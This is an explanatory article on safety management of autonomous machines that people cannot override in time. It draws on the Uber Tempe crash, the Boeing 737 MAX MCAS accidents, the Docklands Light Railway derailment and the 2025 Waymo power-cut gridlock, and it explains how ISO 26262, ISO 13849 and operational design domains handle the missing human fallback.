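# Safety management of autonomous systems that people cannot override in time

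## What safety management is and what changes when nobody can intervene

Safety management is the organised work of finding out how an activity could hurt people and preventing that harm. For an autonomous system, a machine that senses, decides and acts without direct human control while it operates, this work has to cover sudden dangers. For example, a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van in front of a driverless taxi moving at city speed. A delivery drone several kilometres from the person responsible for it may meet a low-flying helicopter on a converging course. A robot arm on an assembly line may swing towards a tray just as a worker reaches into it. Somebody may be supervising each machine, but that person is unlikely to notice, understand and react in time. Protection therefore has to be in place beforehand, in the machine's design and testing, in the limits on where it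 works, or in the habits of the organisation that runs it.

### The cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

The taxi, the drone and the arm have little in common mechanically, but they all repeat the same cycle. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) breaks this cycle into four steps. The system first senses its environment by taking measurements. It then "understands", which here means computing something more abstract from those measurements. In the paper's example, a barometer measures air pressure, and the system derives altitude from it after correcting for temperature and weather. The measured and derived properties together make up the world model, the machine's working picture of its situation. The system uses this model to decide on a course of action, and then it acts. The action changes the surroundings, or at least the machine's place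 in them, so the next cycle starts from a different situation.

Separating the steps helps engineers locate errors. A taxi that mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow has made an error in understanding, but if it recognises the pedestrian and swerves into a cyclist, the error is in deciding, and even a perfect world model would not have prevented the collision. McDermid and colleagues prescribe a separate safety analysis for each kind of error.

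McDermid and colleagues' basic definition of an autonomous system requires only that it can operate independently of human control, so an automatic train on a fenced line qualifies. Newer systems differ in that they work in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, and have objectives that nobody can fully write down. "Drive from York to London" is a complete instruction to a person, who fills in the details on the way. In a driverless car, a computer must fill them in without the understanding of the world that people are taught or pick up as they grow up. McDermid and colleagues regard this transfer of decisions from people to computers as the most fundamental safety problem of autonomy. They rank machine learning second. With machine learning, engineers train the system on examples instead of stating the task, so they never define the objective directly.

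### The four components of a safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) belongs to an organisation, not a machine. *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) describes it as the processes, procedures, management activities and culture by which an organisation keeps its operations safe. The approach reflects a change in how people explain accidents, with more attention to how the organisation behind an error writes its procedures, trains its staff and how seriously it takes known safety problems. The FAA's *Safety Management System*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, divides an SMS into the same four components as British aviation guidance. A factory introducing an automated pallet system, one of the deployments McDermid and Parsons have in mind, would need something new under each component.

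- Safety policy commits senior management to safety goals and sets out the methods and responsibilities for meeting them. At the factory it would extend to the contract with the robot's supplier, including how fast an engineer must come out and how much the supplier may attempt remotely first.
- Safety risk management identifies hazards, assesses the risk and puts controls in place. One hazard is a remote command that starts a vehicle while a technician is working on it. The control is a maintenance procedure that disables remote operation and isolates the autonomous functions.
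- Safety assurance checks that the controls go on working and picks up hazards that the earlier analysis missed. If monitoring reveals a fault in the autonomous functions, the factory might bar the vehicles from certain areas for a time.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Staff need an up-to-date idea of how the vehicles behave and which functions are switched on, since a software update can change both.

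Risk management and assurance form a loop. In the FAA scheme, an organisation that accepts a risk then monitors it in routine operation. If monitoring reveals a new hazard, or a control that does not work, the organisation returns to the start of the risk analysis. Organisations learn through this loop, and for an autonomous system it needs additions, such as data storage and accident procedures.

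Safety management is also slow. McDermid and Parsons envisage some near-real-time monitoring, but much of the analysis they describe happens daily, weekly or monthly. Such reviews can prevent the next accident, and with enough foresight the first one, but they cannot stop a vehicle that is already heading for someone. In conventional operations, a driver, pilot or machine operator provided a much faster loop inside this slow one by noticing that something was wrong and acting on it.

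### High authority and the "real issue"

How much changes when the person who could intervene is removed depends on whether somebody else can still step in. McDermid and Parsons explain in a footnote that UK civil aviation counts a system as autonomous only where human intervention is impossible. If a remote operator can intervene to some extent over a working link, the system is "automatic with high authority". The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024) describes high authority systems as those that evaluate data, select a course of action and carry it out without human input, and gives flight control and engine control systems as examples. Authority here means how much a system can bring about, so a flight computer that can command only a shallow roll has less authority than a crew that can command a steep one.

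Some safety-critical industries have managed machines of this kind for many years, and their safety management systems reflect that experience. McDermid and Parsons say the "real issue" is systems in which people cannot realistically intervene. Their examples are some land and air vehicles, and collaborative robots, or "cobots", which work beside people in factories without a cage. They also include systems in which AI supports decisions, because staff have to work around behaviour that is hard to predict or explain.

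The word "realistically" matters because the law draws the line elsewhere. UK regulations define an autonomous operation as one in which an uncrewed aircraft flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, adopted this definition and noted how much it leaves out. According to the official guidance, a drone that loses its link and flies home on a pre-programmed routine is not operating autonomously. *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the project's final report, recommends keeping the distinction. Anyone who can override the aircraft, even if only by exception, remains a remote pilot with a pilot's duties. If nobody can, responsibility shifts towards the operator, the person or company that runs the flights.

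This allocates duties clearly, as the Commission intended, but it does not settle whether the remote pilot could act in time. In the helicopter encounter, the link may be working perfectly and the flight may be remotely piloted in law, yet nobody on the ground can do anything useful in the few seconds that matter. The Civil Aviation Authority accepts this in its guidance, under which the aircraft must deal with the risk itself, with full authority if necessary, when the hazard is immediate and signal delay or other factors leave a human too little time.

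Two technical scales that the Law Commission reviewed deal more directly with whether people can intervene. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, reserves its highest level of automation for functions in which a human cannot intervene in real time, "either due to practical limitations or deliberate exclusion". There can be a case for deliberate exclusion. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a level for AI systems whose decisions people cannot override, and its example is a system that keeps an aircraft safe after human oversight has been lost.

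Which machines count as autonomous therefore depends heavily on the definition. In April 2024 the Civil Aviation Authority stated that no drone system yet met its definition, partly because certification rules required every system to respond in the same way to the same inputs. Outside aviation law, the word has the broader sense that McDermid and colleagues give it, which clearly includes driverless taxis and cobots.

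### What the operator used to do

Conventional safety engineering relies on the operator as the last barrier, sometimes explicitly. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which is protection against harm caused by malfunctioning electrical, electronic or software parts. Engineers using it rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how controllable it is, which largely means whether a driver could still avoid the harm. A fault that most drivers could handle needs less stringent engineering. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the controllability rating becomes problematic when the vehicle has no driver. If engineers can't count on a driver's skill, the same fault needs a stronger technical defence.

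Drivers also did work that was not reflected in any rating. Koopman and Widen identify four tasks that the industry had always left to them: coping with objects and events that nobody had listed in advance, keeping the vehicle within its operating limits, fitting in with other road users, and respecting legal and ethical constraints. Designers can state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain, but drivers used to judge when the weather was too bad to set out. An autonomous vehicle has to recognise when it has left those conditions, and a system built on machine learning may be unable to do so. If its training data contained too few people in yellow clothing, it may not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic as a construction worker, or even as a person.

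More testing reduces the problem but may not end it. Koopman and Widen argue that road hazards may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds of event that are each very rare. If so, developers could remove every hazard they met in testing and still release a vehicle that faced substantial risk from hazards they had not met.

One of Koopman and Widen's cases shows how much safety depended on a driver's ordinary awareness. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the person and pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. Clearing the lane is reasonable after most collisions, and the company tried to present the event as a freak accident that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen disagree because a vehicle that has just struck someone should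 not move before establishing where that person is. They seem to be right, and their objection suggests that whether an event is "unforeseen" depends partly on how hard anyone looked for it. An attentive driver might have compensated for the gap in the analysis without anyone noticing it.

Human operators were never perfectly reliable. In one case, the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a train operator had recognised a person on the track and still did not stop. It concluded that the repetitive work of supervising an automatic train may reduce attention. But even an unreliable operator could improvise in a situation that no engineer or manager had anticipated. When nobody can intervene, either the design or the organisation has to deal with such situations. The design needs some response that works even when the machine cannot tell what is wrong, while the organisation can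 restrict the machine beforehand and correct it afterwards.

McDermid and colleagues include in their method a separate phase for operation outside the intended conditions, because handing control back to a human may be impracticable or unethical. The results go into the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. McDermid and Parsons concede that it may not be obvious what to do in cases the safety management system (SMS) does not cover, such as a collision with another autonomous system that should not have been on the site, or people behaving unexpectedly around the machine. They recommend a full review of the SMS once the changes for the new system are in place. A review should expose conflicts between old and new procedures, but it is less clear how it would identify events that nobody has anticipated.

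### Protected track and open surroundings

The Docklands Light Railway in London has run driverless trains since 1987. McDermid and colleagues cite it as an older kind of autonomous system, one of several in rail with good safety records. They attribute this success to well-defined and partly controlled surroundings, where physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and signalling governs train movements.

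The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train, near Deptford Bridge station, London* (2009) describes how each Docklands train runs inside its own safety zone, which no other train can enter. The on-board computer is in constant contact with a central one, and if the transmission breaks, the train stops until it receives authority to continue. A member of staff on board checks tickets and works the doors. That person can also drive the train or apply the emergency brake, but does not normally watch the line ahead.

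The train did not monitor the track either. In July 2020 the Office of Rail and Road (2020), the rail safety regulator, wrote to a coroner after a death on the railway that no off-the-shelf technology existed to detect people on the track and stop approaching trains. The railway had rejected platform screen doors as too expensive for the number of people who got onto the track. Its defences included platform markings, alarm points, random checks of camera footage and ten places on each vehicle from which staff could brake. The regulator judged these measures appropriate and "reasonably practicable", which is the legal test. In terms of the four-step cycle, the trains sensed very little of what lay in front of them. Their world model could leave people out because fences and station design kept people off the line nearly all the time.

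Keeping the track clear takes organisation as well as fences. On 4 April 2008 the first morning train from Lewisham, running automatically with 59 people on board, hit a steel drilling jig that night workers had left across a rail on a viaduct about seven metres high. The train derailed, but nobody was hurt. The railway's procedure required an empty "sweep train" to run at reduced speed before passenger services began, with a member of staff at the front looking for obstructions. The controller had told the agent on this train to sweep the line in both directions. The agent replied that he would make the return trip in normal automatic mode, and the controller did not correct him. The train therefore picked up passengers on the return trip and hit the jig at about 37 km/h, while the agent was standing at the second set of doors. He felt the violent motion and turned his door key, which applied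 the emergency brakes five seconds after the impact.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch traced the accident to the work site, where no procedure required a systematic check for equipment that could derail a train. It did not blame the automatic control, and its recommendations included a review of the operating company's safety management systems. On protected track, then, the SMS has to guard against many of the hazards that a driver once watched for, and a misunderstanding over the radio can make it fail.

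Aviation and manufacturing also use barriers. Regulators can set aside segregated airspace for drones, and outside it the Civil Aviation Authority requires autonomous drones to carry an approved means of detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Conventional factory robots work in cages, whereas cobots are useful because they don't need one. Without a barrier, the machine has to detect the people or aircraft that the barrier would have kept away. Driverless taxis have never had a barrier, because pedestrians are entitled to be on the street.

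## Why people cannot step in quickly enough

Where no barrier keeps people away from a machine, a supervisor can prevent an accident only if the whole intervention fits into the time that is left. As a sum, the condition is:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + machine response time < time to harm

The time to harm is the time until the collision if nobody acts. The machine response time is how long the machine needs after the person acts, for example to brake to a standstill.

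### Worked examples for a car and a robot

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The time to harm is 20 ÷ 13.9, or about 1.4 seconds, and braking takes a large share of it. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds at full speed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by US accident investigators on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, gives a realistic value for *a*. The Volvo SUV in that crash could brake at 0.92 g on the dry road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, braking takes up 0.77 seconds of the time to harm, which leaves the driver 0.67 seconds to notice the pedestrian, decide to brake and get a foot to the pedal.

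A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second reaches a hand 0.3 metres away in 0.3 seconds. If the hand is moving towards the arm at the same speed, they meet in 0.15 seconds, and the arm needs part of that time to stop.

Few people can take over that quickly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which 4,556 people took back control of a self-driving car. The fastest group average in any study was 0.69 seconds, which is slightly longer than the time available in the car and more than twice the time available at the robot. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 38 metres in that time.

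People can still try to step in by constantly watching the machine, taking over when it signals them to, pressing a stop button, or helping remotely.

### Continuous supervision and the Tempe crash

A supervisor who never looks away has the best chance of intervening in time, because they can notice a problem quickly. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group relied on this kind of supervision when it tested its self-driving cars on public roads. An operator sat behind the wheel of each car, instructed to watch the road, keep both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself at about 72 km/h along a lit road in Tempe. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

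The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each switch. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

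Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in such an emergency because it was concerned about false alarms. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software also generated a plan to slow down gradually. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

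The operator was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show, for about five of the six seconds before the impact. She looked up about one second before the impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h and killed her.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator in the Tempe crash would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres away, with the pedestrian in plain view. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped it in time. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but the operator noticed the pedestrian too late.

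Continuous supervision, however, tends to wear down attention. The operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same road earlier in the trip. The NTSB saw this as both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that sets in when a system rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Research in settings from air traffic control to industrial monitoring suggests that people get worse at catching failures as failures get rarer. Improving the automation therefore makes its supervisor less reliable, at least until the system no longer needs one.

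The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's safety management as a contributing cause. It found weaknesses in all four components of a safety management system. Uber's test group had no safety division and no safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and the company might have realized from this that the problem was common.

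Uber had removed two other defences. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

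When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator and left Volvo's braking on. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Such cameras reduce the time it takes to notice a problem, but the company now needs someone to monitor the operators.

### Taking over on request

In a car with conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. Researchers usually study this handover in a driving simulator, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. In the simulator, the car drives itself while a volunteer sits in it, often reading, texting or watching something. Then an alarm sounds, or a hazard such as a stationary vehicle appears, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press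 a button.

The average time that groups of drivers took to resume control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were not necessarily slow. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, most of which left eight seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to separate the causes of these differences.

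| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long instead of short time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by display only | −1.41 s |

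The results for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Another analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and found a much larger effect for alerts, a 64.7% reduction in takeover time. Head-up displays, which show information in the driver's line of sight, reduced it by 14.8%. The analysis also links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, so even the direction of some effects is uncertain.

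UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, allows ten seconds for the transition. Except in severe failures, the car must wait at least that long before beginning its fallback, the manoeuvre it performs when the driver does not respond. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time. It is also consistent with two earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues. One concluded that less than seven seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver, and the other that ten seconds is adequate.

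But a rule of this kind has to protect slow drivers too. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the meta-analysis used averages, that individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions are the outliers. Conditions that raised the average response time also tended to increase the variation between drivers. Response time was measured only up to the driver's first action, whether or not it was a good one, and someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds may not yet know what is in the next lane.

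The car also has to detect the problem ten seconds ahead. At 72 km/h, the speed of the Uber car, that means 200 metres away. The Uber car's long-range radar reached at most 180 metres, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, reached a little over 100. In Tempe, the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. A ten-second request suits events that the car can predict from a map, such as the end of the motorway section on which the system works. It comes too late for a pedestrian in the road, so Regulation 157 requires the car itself to respond to an imminent collision.

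### Assumed reaction times in the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers have also relied on human reaction times. The Boeing 737 MAX is a piloted airliner rather than an autonomous system, but one of its functions could move a control surface without a command from either pilot. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

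The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked in the aircraft as first delivered. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser whenever the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was high enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

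Boeing had to rate how dangerous an unwanted activation of MCAS would be. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the sensor failure that might cause this, so the pilots faced none of the failure's other effects, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, this was partly because Boeing had concluded that pilots could react within four seconds. The rating determined the safety requirements for the design, much as a controllability rating does for a car.

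Boeing already had evidence that pilots could take longer than four seconds to respond. CBS News reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". The preliminary findings of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) put the time pilots had to respond at ten seconds or less. One slow response doesn't show how most pilots would perform, but it was reason enough not to treat four seconds as a safe upper limit.

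On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610. The crew repeatedly countered it, but not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could react successfully within ten seconds, according to committee chair Peter DeFazio at a hearing covered in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The agency also projected that MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the model's service life if nobody corrected the problem. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

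The control column was shaking, so the pilots almost certainly knew something was wrong, but they had difficulty deciding what to do. The NTSB found that several simultaneous alerts increase a crew's workload and make it harder to choose the right procedure, and that Boeing had not examined this effect. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

The flight before Lion Air 610, on the same aircraft and with the same fault, landed safely. In its final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit's spare seat. This pilot recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Not having to fly the aircraft probably helped the third pilot work this out.

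### The emergency stop

The cutout switches work roughly like an emergency stop on a factory machine. They can stop the system but cannot undo what it has already done. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew used them too, soon after the second MCAS activation. That stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser out of position, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that somebody had restored the power. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

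A factory worker usually has much less time than a pilot. Someone reaching into a tray as a robot arm swings towards it would have to see the arm, find the stop button and press it in under 0.3 seconds. The button may be out of reach, especially if the arm has already pinned the hand that would press it. A colleague standing at the button would hardly do better. In one of the quickest experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average, during which the robot arm would travel 0.87 metres.

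People therefore tend to brake or press the stop button after contact. The Uber operator braked 0.7 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, and the attendant on the Docklands train that derailed in 2008 applied the emergency brakes five seconds after the impact. A late stop can still limit an injury or keep a faulty machine from hurting the next person. An emergency stop can prevent harm altogether if the danger builds slowly, as when a load begins to lean, but it is of little use against a sudden movement at close range.

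### Remote help and the San Francisco power cut

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ people in control rooms. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the vehicle over a data link. In remote assistance, the person responds to queries from the system or suggests a route, while the system keeps control.

Remote driving adds two delays, because the picture has to reach the driver and the driver's command has to travel back to the vehicle. At 50 km/h a car moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the two delays came to 0.3 seconds, they would use up almost half of the 0.67 seconds that a driver in the car would have had to react to the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The remote driver also sees only what the cameras show, and cannot intervene if the link fails.

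With remote assistance, the vehicle handles emergencies itself and requests help when a situation is unclear and there is time to wait. One person can look after several vehicles because they seldom need help at the same moment. But on Saturday 20 December 2025, a great many needed help at once during a power cut in San Francisco. The cut hit nearly a third of the city, and at one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

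Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes part of the trouble to a safety precaution. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. The company does not specify who answers these requests. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes them as going to a human, and a news report carried by LexisNexis mentions a team of "fleet response" agents.

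The confirmation requests contributed to the gridlock, but it is hard to tell how much. Waymo names the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals as the main causes of the citywide gridlock, and it gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times. Some of the stranded cars may have been waiting for an answer while others were stuck behind them.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company has 20 agents who each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, with 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises that to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five minutes. Hiring more agents would raise the limit, but to prevent backlogs the company would need enough agents for its worst day.

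Answering every request may not clear the street either. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Someone then has to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car separately.

Remote staff are much more useful when they have minutes to spare. A car stopped short of a dark junction usually does little harm by waiting half a minute, and a person can use that time to work out, say, whether a police officer is waving traffic through. Waymo says the confirmations had been effective during smaller outages. It also intervened successfully over a longer period that day, suspending the service as the outage went on, directing its cars to pull over and park, and returning them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark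 junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means a person checks fewer crossings.

On 4 July 2026 Waymo cars got stuck again, this time in the traffic around a fireworks display that drew more than 100,000 people to San Francisco's waterfront. News Anyway reported that the cars blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people. The mayor asked the state to make robotaxi companies prove, among other things, that they can quickly clear disabled vehicles from lanes.

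California had just set a two-minute limit for a related task. Under rules that took effect on 1 July, companies must be able to move their vehicles out of designated emergency areas within two minutes of an instruction, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Two minutes may well be enough for an agent with one car to move, but the 20 agents in the example could deal with only 80 cars in that time, and any car further back in the queue would miss the limit.

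## Defining the operating conditions and finding the hazards in advance

Because people often cannot intervene in time, engineers have to identify dangerous situations before the system encounters them and decide how much protection each one needs.

### How removing the human raises the risk rating

Engineers using ISO 26262 rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the standard's table to a sum. If none of the three numbers is zero, a total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

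A fault that makes a car drift slowly towards oncoming traffic could cause a fatal head-on collision (S3), and cars spend much of their time on roads with oncoming traffic (E4). A driver with both hands on the wheel could easily correct the drift (C1), so the total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or level B. Without a driver, C1 becomes C3, which raises the total to 10 and the required level to D.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) had to choose a controllability rating for vehicles that handle their own fallback. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262. They chose C3 because such a vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals, and because no rule required another system that could compensate for a lane-centring failure. They also rated partly automated cars twice, once with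 an engaged driver and once with a distracted one, since distraction is a foreseeable misuse. C3 is a cautious choice because the standard's definition of controllability covers everyone involved, including a pedestrian who might jump clear, though a pedestrian seldom has more time than a driver would.

Level D affects the whole vehicle. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), the driving system needs redundancy in most of its elements so that no single fault can keep it from reaching a minimal risk condition. This is the stable state, usually a stop, that the system's fallback is meant to reach. Steering and brakes from an existing model inherit the higher level, so engineers have to reanalyse parts designed for a car with a driver. The target rate for dangerous random hardware failures falls from one in 10 million hours at level B to one in 100 million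 hours at level D.

Factory engineers make a similar calculation with ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. They rate how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine the required performance level, from a to e. A robot arm that could seriously injure someone and works near people all day needs level d if a worker has a realistic chance of avoiding the injury, and level e if avoidance is "scarcely possible".

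DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, explains that engineers should choose "scarcely possible" if the danger arises too quickly, people have no room to get away, or they can hardly perceive it. This applies even when the staff are skilled. The arm in the earlier example reaches a hand in 0.3 seconds, so it needs level e however well the company trains its workers.

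Designers usually reach level e with the standard's Category 4 structure. Its self-checks must detect 99% of dangerous failures, and the safety function must still work after up to two undetected ones have accumulated. Designers cannot justify level e solely by arguing that certain faults will never happen. These requirements make it very likely that a stop command will work when the controller sends it, but they do not ensure that camera software will recognise a person and send the command. DGUV notes that the standard's software chapter has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

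A dependable fallback can make up for part of the lost controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how reliably a vehicle hands control to its fallback and reaches a safe state before the fault causes harm. It uses four classes, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable fallback), and compares the class that the designers claim with the class that tests support in a particular place. Designers might claim T1 for a car that reliably pulls over, but tests might support only T2 on a road with a blocked shoulder, where the car has to stop in its lane. The developer would then have to test further, qualify the claim or exclude such roads. The thresholds still need calibrating, so the proposal is more a way to expose weak claims than a finished rating. The paper also proposes measuring how well people nearby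 can anticipate the vehicle's movements, which seems sensible because they are the only people who can still avoid the collision.

### Writing down the operating conditions

These ratings depend on where the machine works. A car confined to one-way streets would rarely meet the oncoming traffic that made the drift dangerous. Developers therefore have to write down the operational design domain (ODD) before they can assign them.

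In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins list six definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) from the car industry, and some of them conflict. One covers everything that a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, while another covers only the domain in which it can operate safely. Black ice belongs in the ODD under the first definition if the car might encounter it, but under the second only once the developer has shown that the car can drive on it safely. Two engineers who use the same term may therefore disagree about whether anyone has analysed driving on ice.

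Another difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. Osborne and Hawkins prefer to start with a rough description of the operating conditions and add detail when a safety analysis shows a need for it. They advise against listing every object that might appear, with its size, colour and texture, and every person's height and clothing, because most of this detail has no effect on safety and may lead to an over-engineered design. For example, "moisture" is enough at first. Once the designers have chosen tyres and cameras, they can work out whether the danger comes from a wet floor, a wet lens or both. Each design decision leads to a new analysis, which may change the description again.

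The ODD often changes after release too. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that a small, low-speed service can grow into one with entirely different capabilities. The agency has therefore stopped relying on a single set of fixed conditions for the lifetime of driverless vehicles that it exempts from its standards. Developers must reopen the hazard analysis with each expansion, which can be a lot of work. One method described in Autonomous Vehicle International divides the ODD into representative road segments, each with up to 36 pre-crash scenarios. A city with 50 kinds of segment could have up to 1,800 scenarios, not counting variations in weather.

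### From operating conditions to requirements

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, sets out a procedure that works for any autonomous system. The first four stages lead from the operating conditions to requirements for individual parts. Suppose a company wants a mobile robot to carry bins across a warehouse aisle that pedestrians and forklift trucks also use.

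In stage 1 the developers describe what the robot will do on its own, where it will do it and which situations may arise. This robot drives and avoids obstacles, but people load it. The ODD (an "operational domain model" in SACE) includes the aisle, the lighting, the people and trucks, and possible spills. It also has to include the translucent door, which a lidar may fail to detect. The developers then write operating scenarios that unfold over time, such as one in which the robot leaves a storage bay, reaches the aisle, finds somebody standing in its path and arrives at the other side. They validate all this by asking experienced people to review it, running simulations, and comparing the scenarios with records from robots already in operation.

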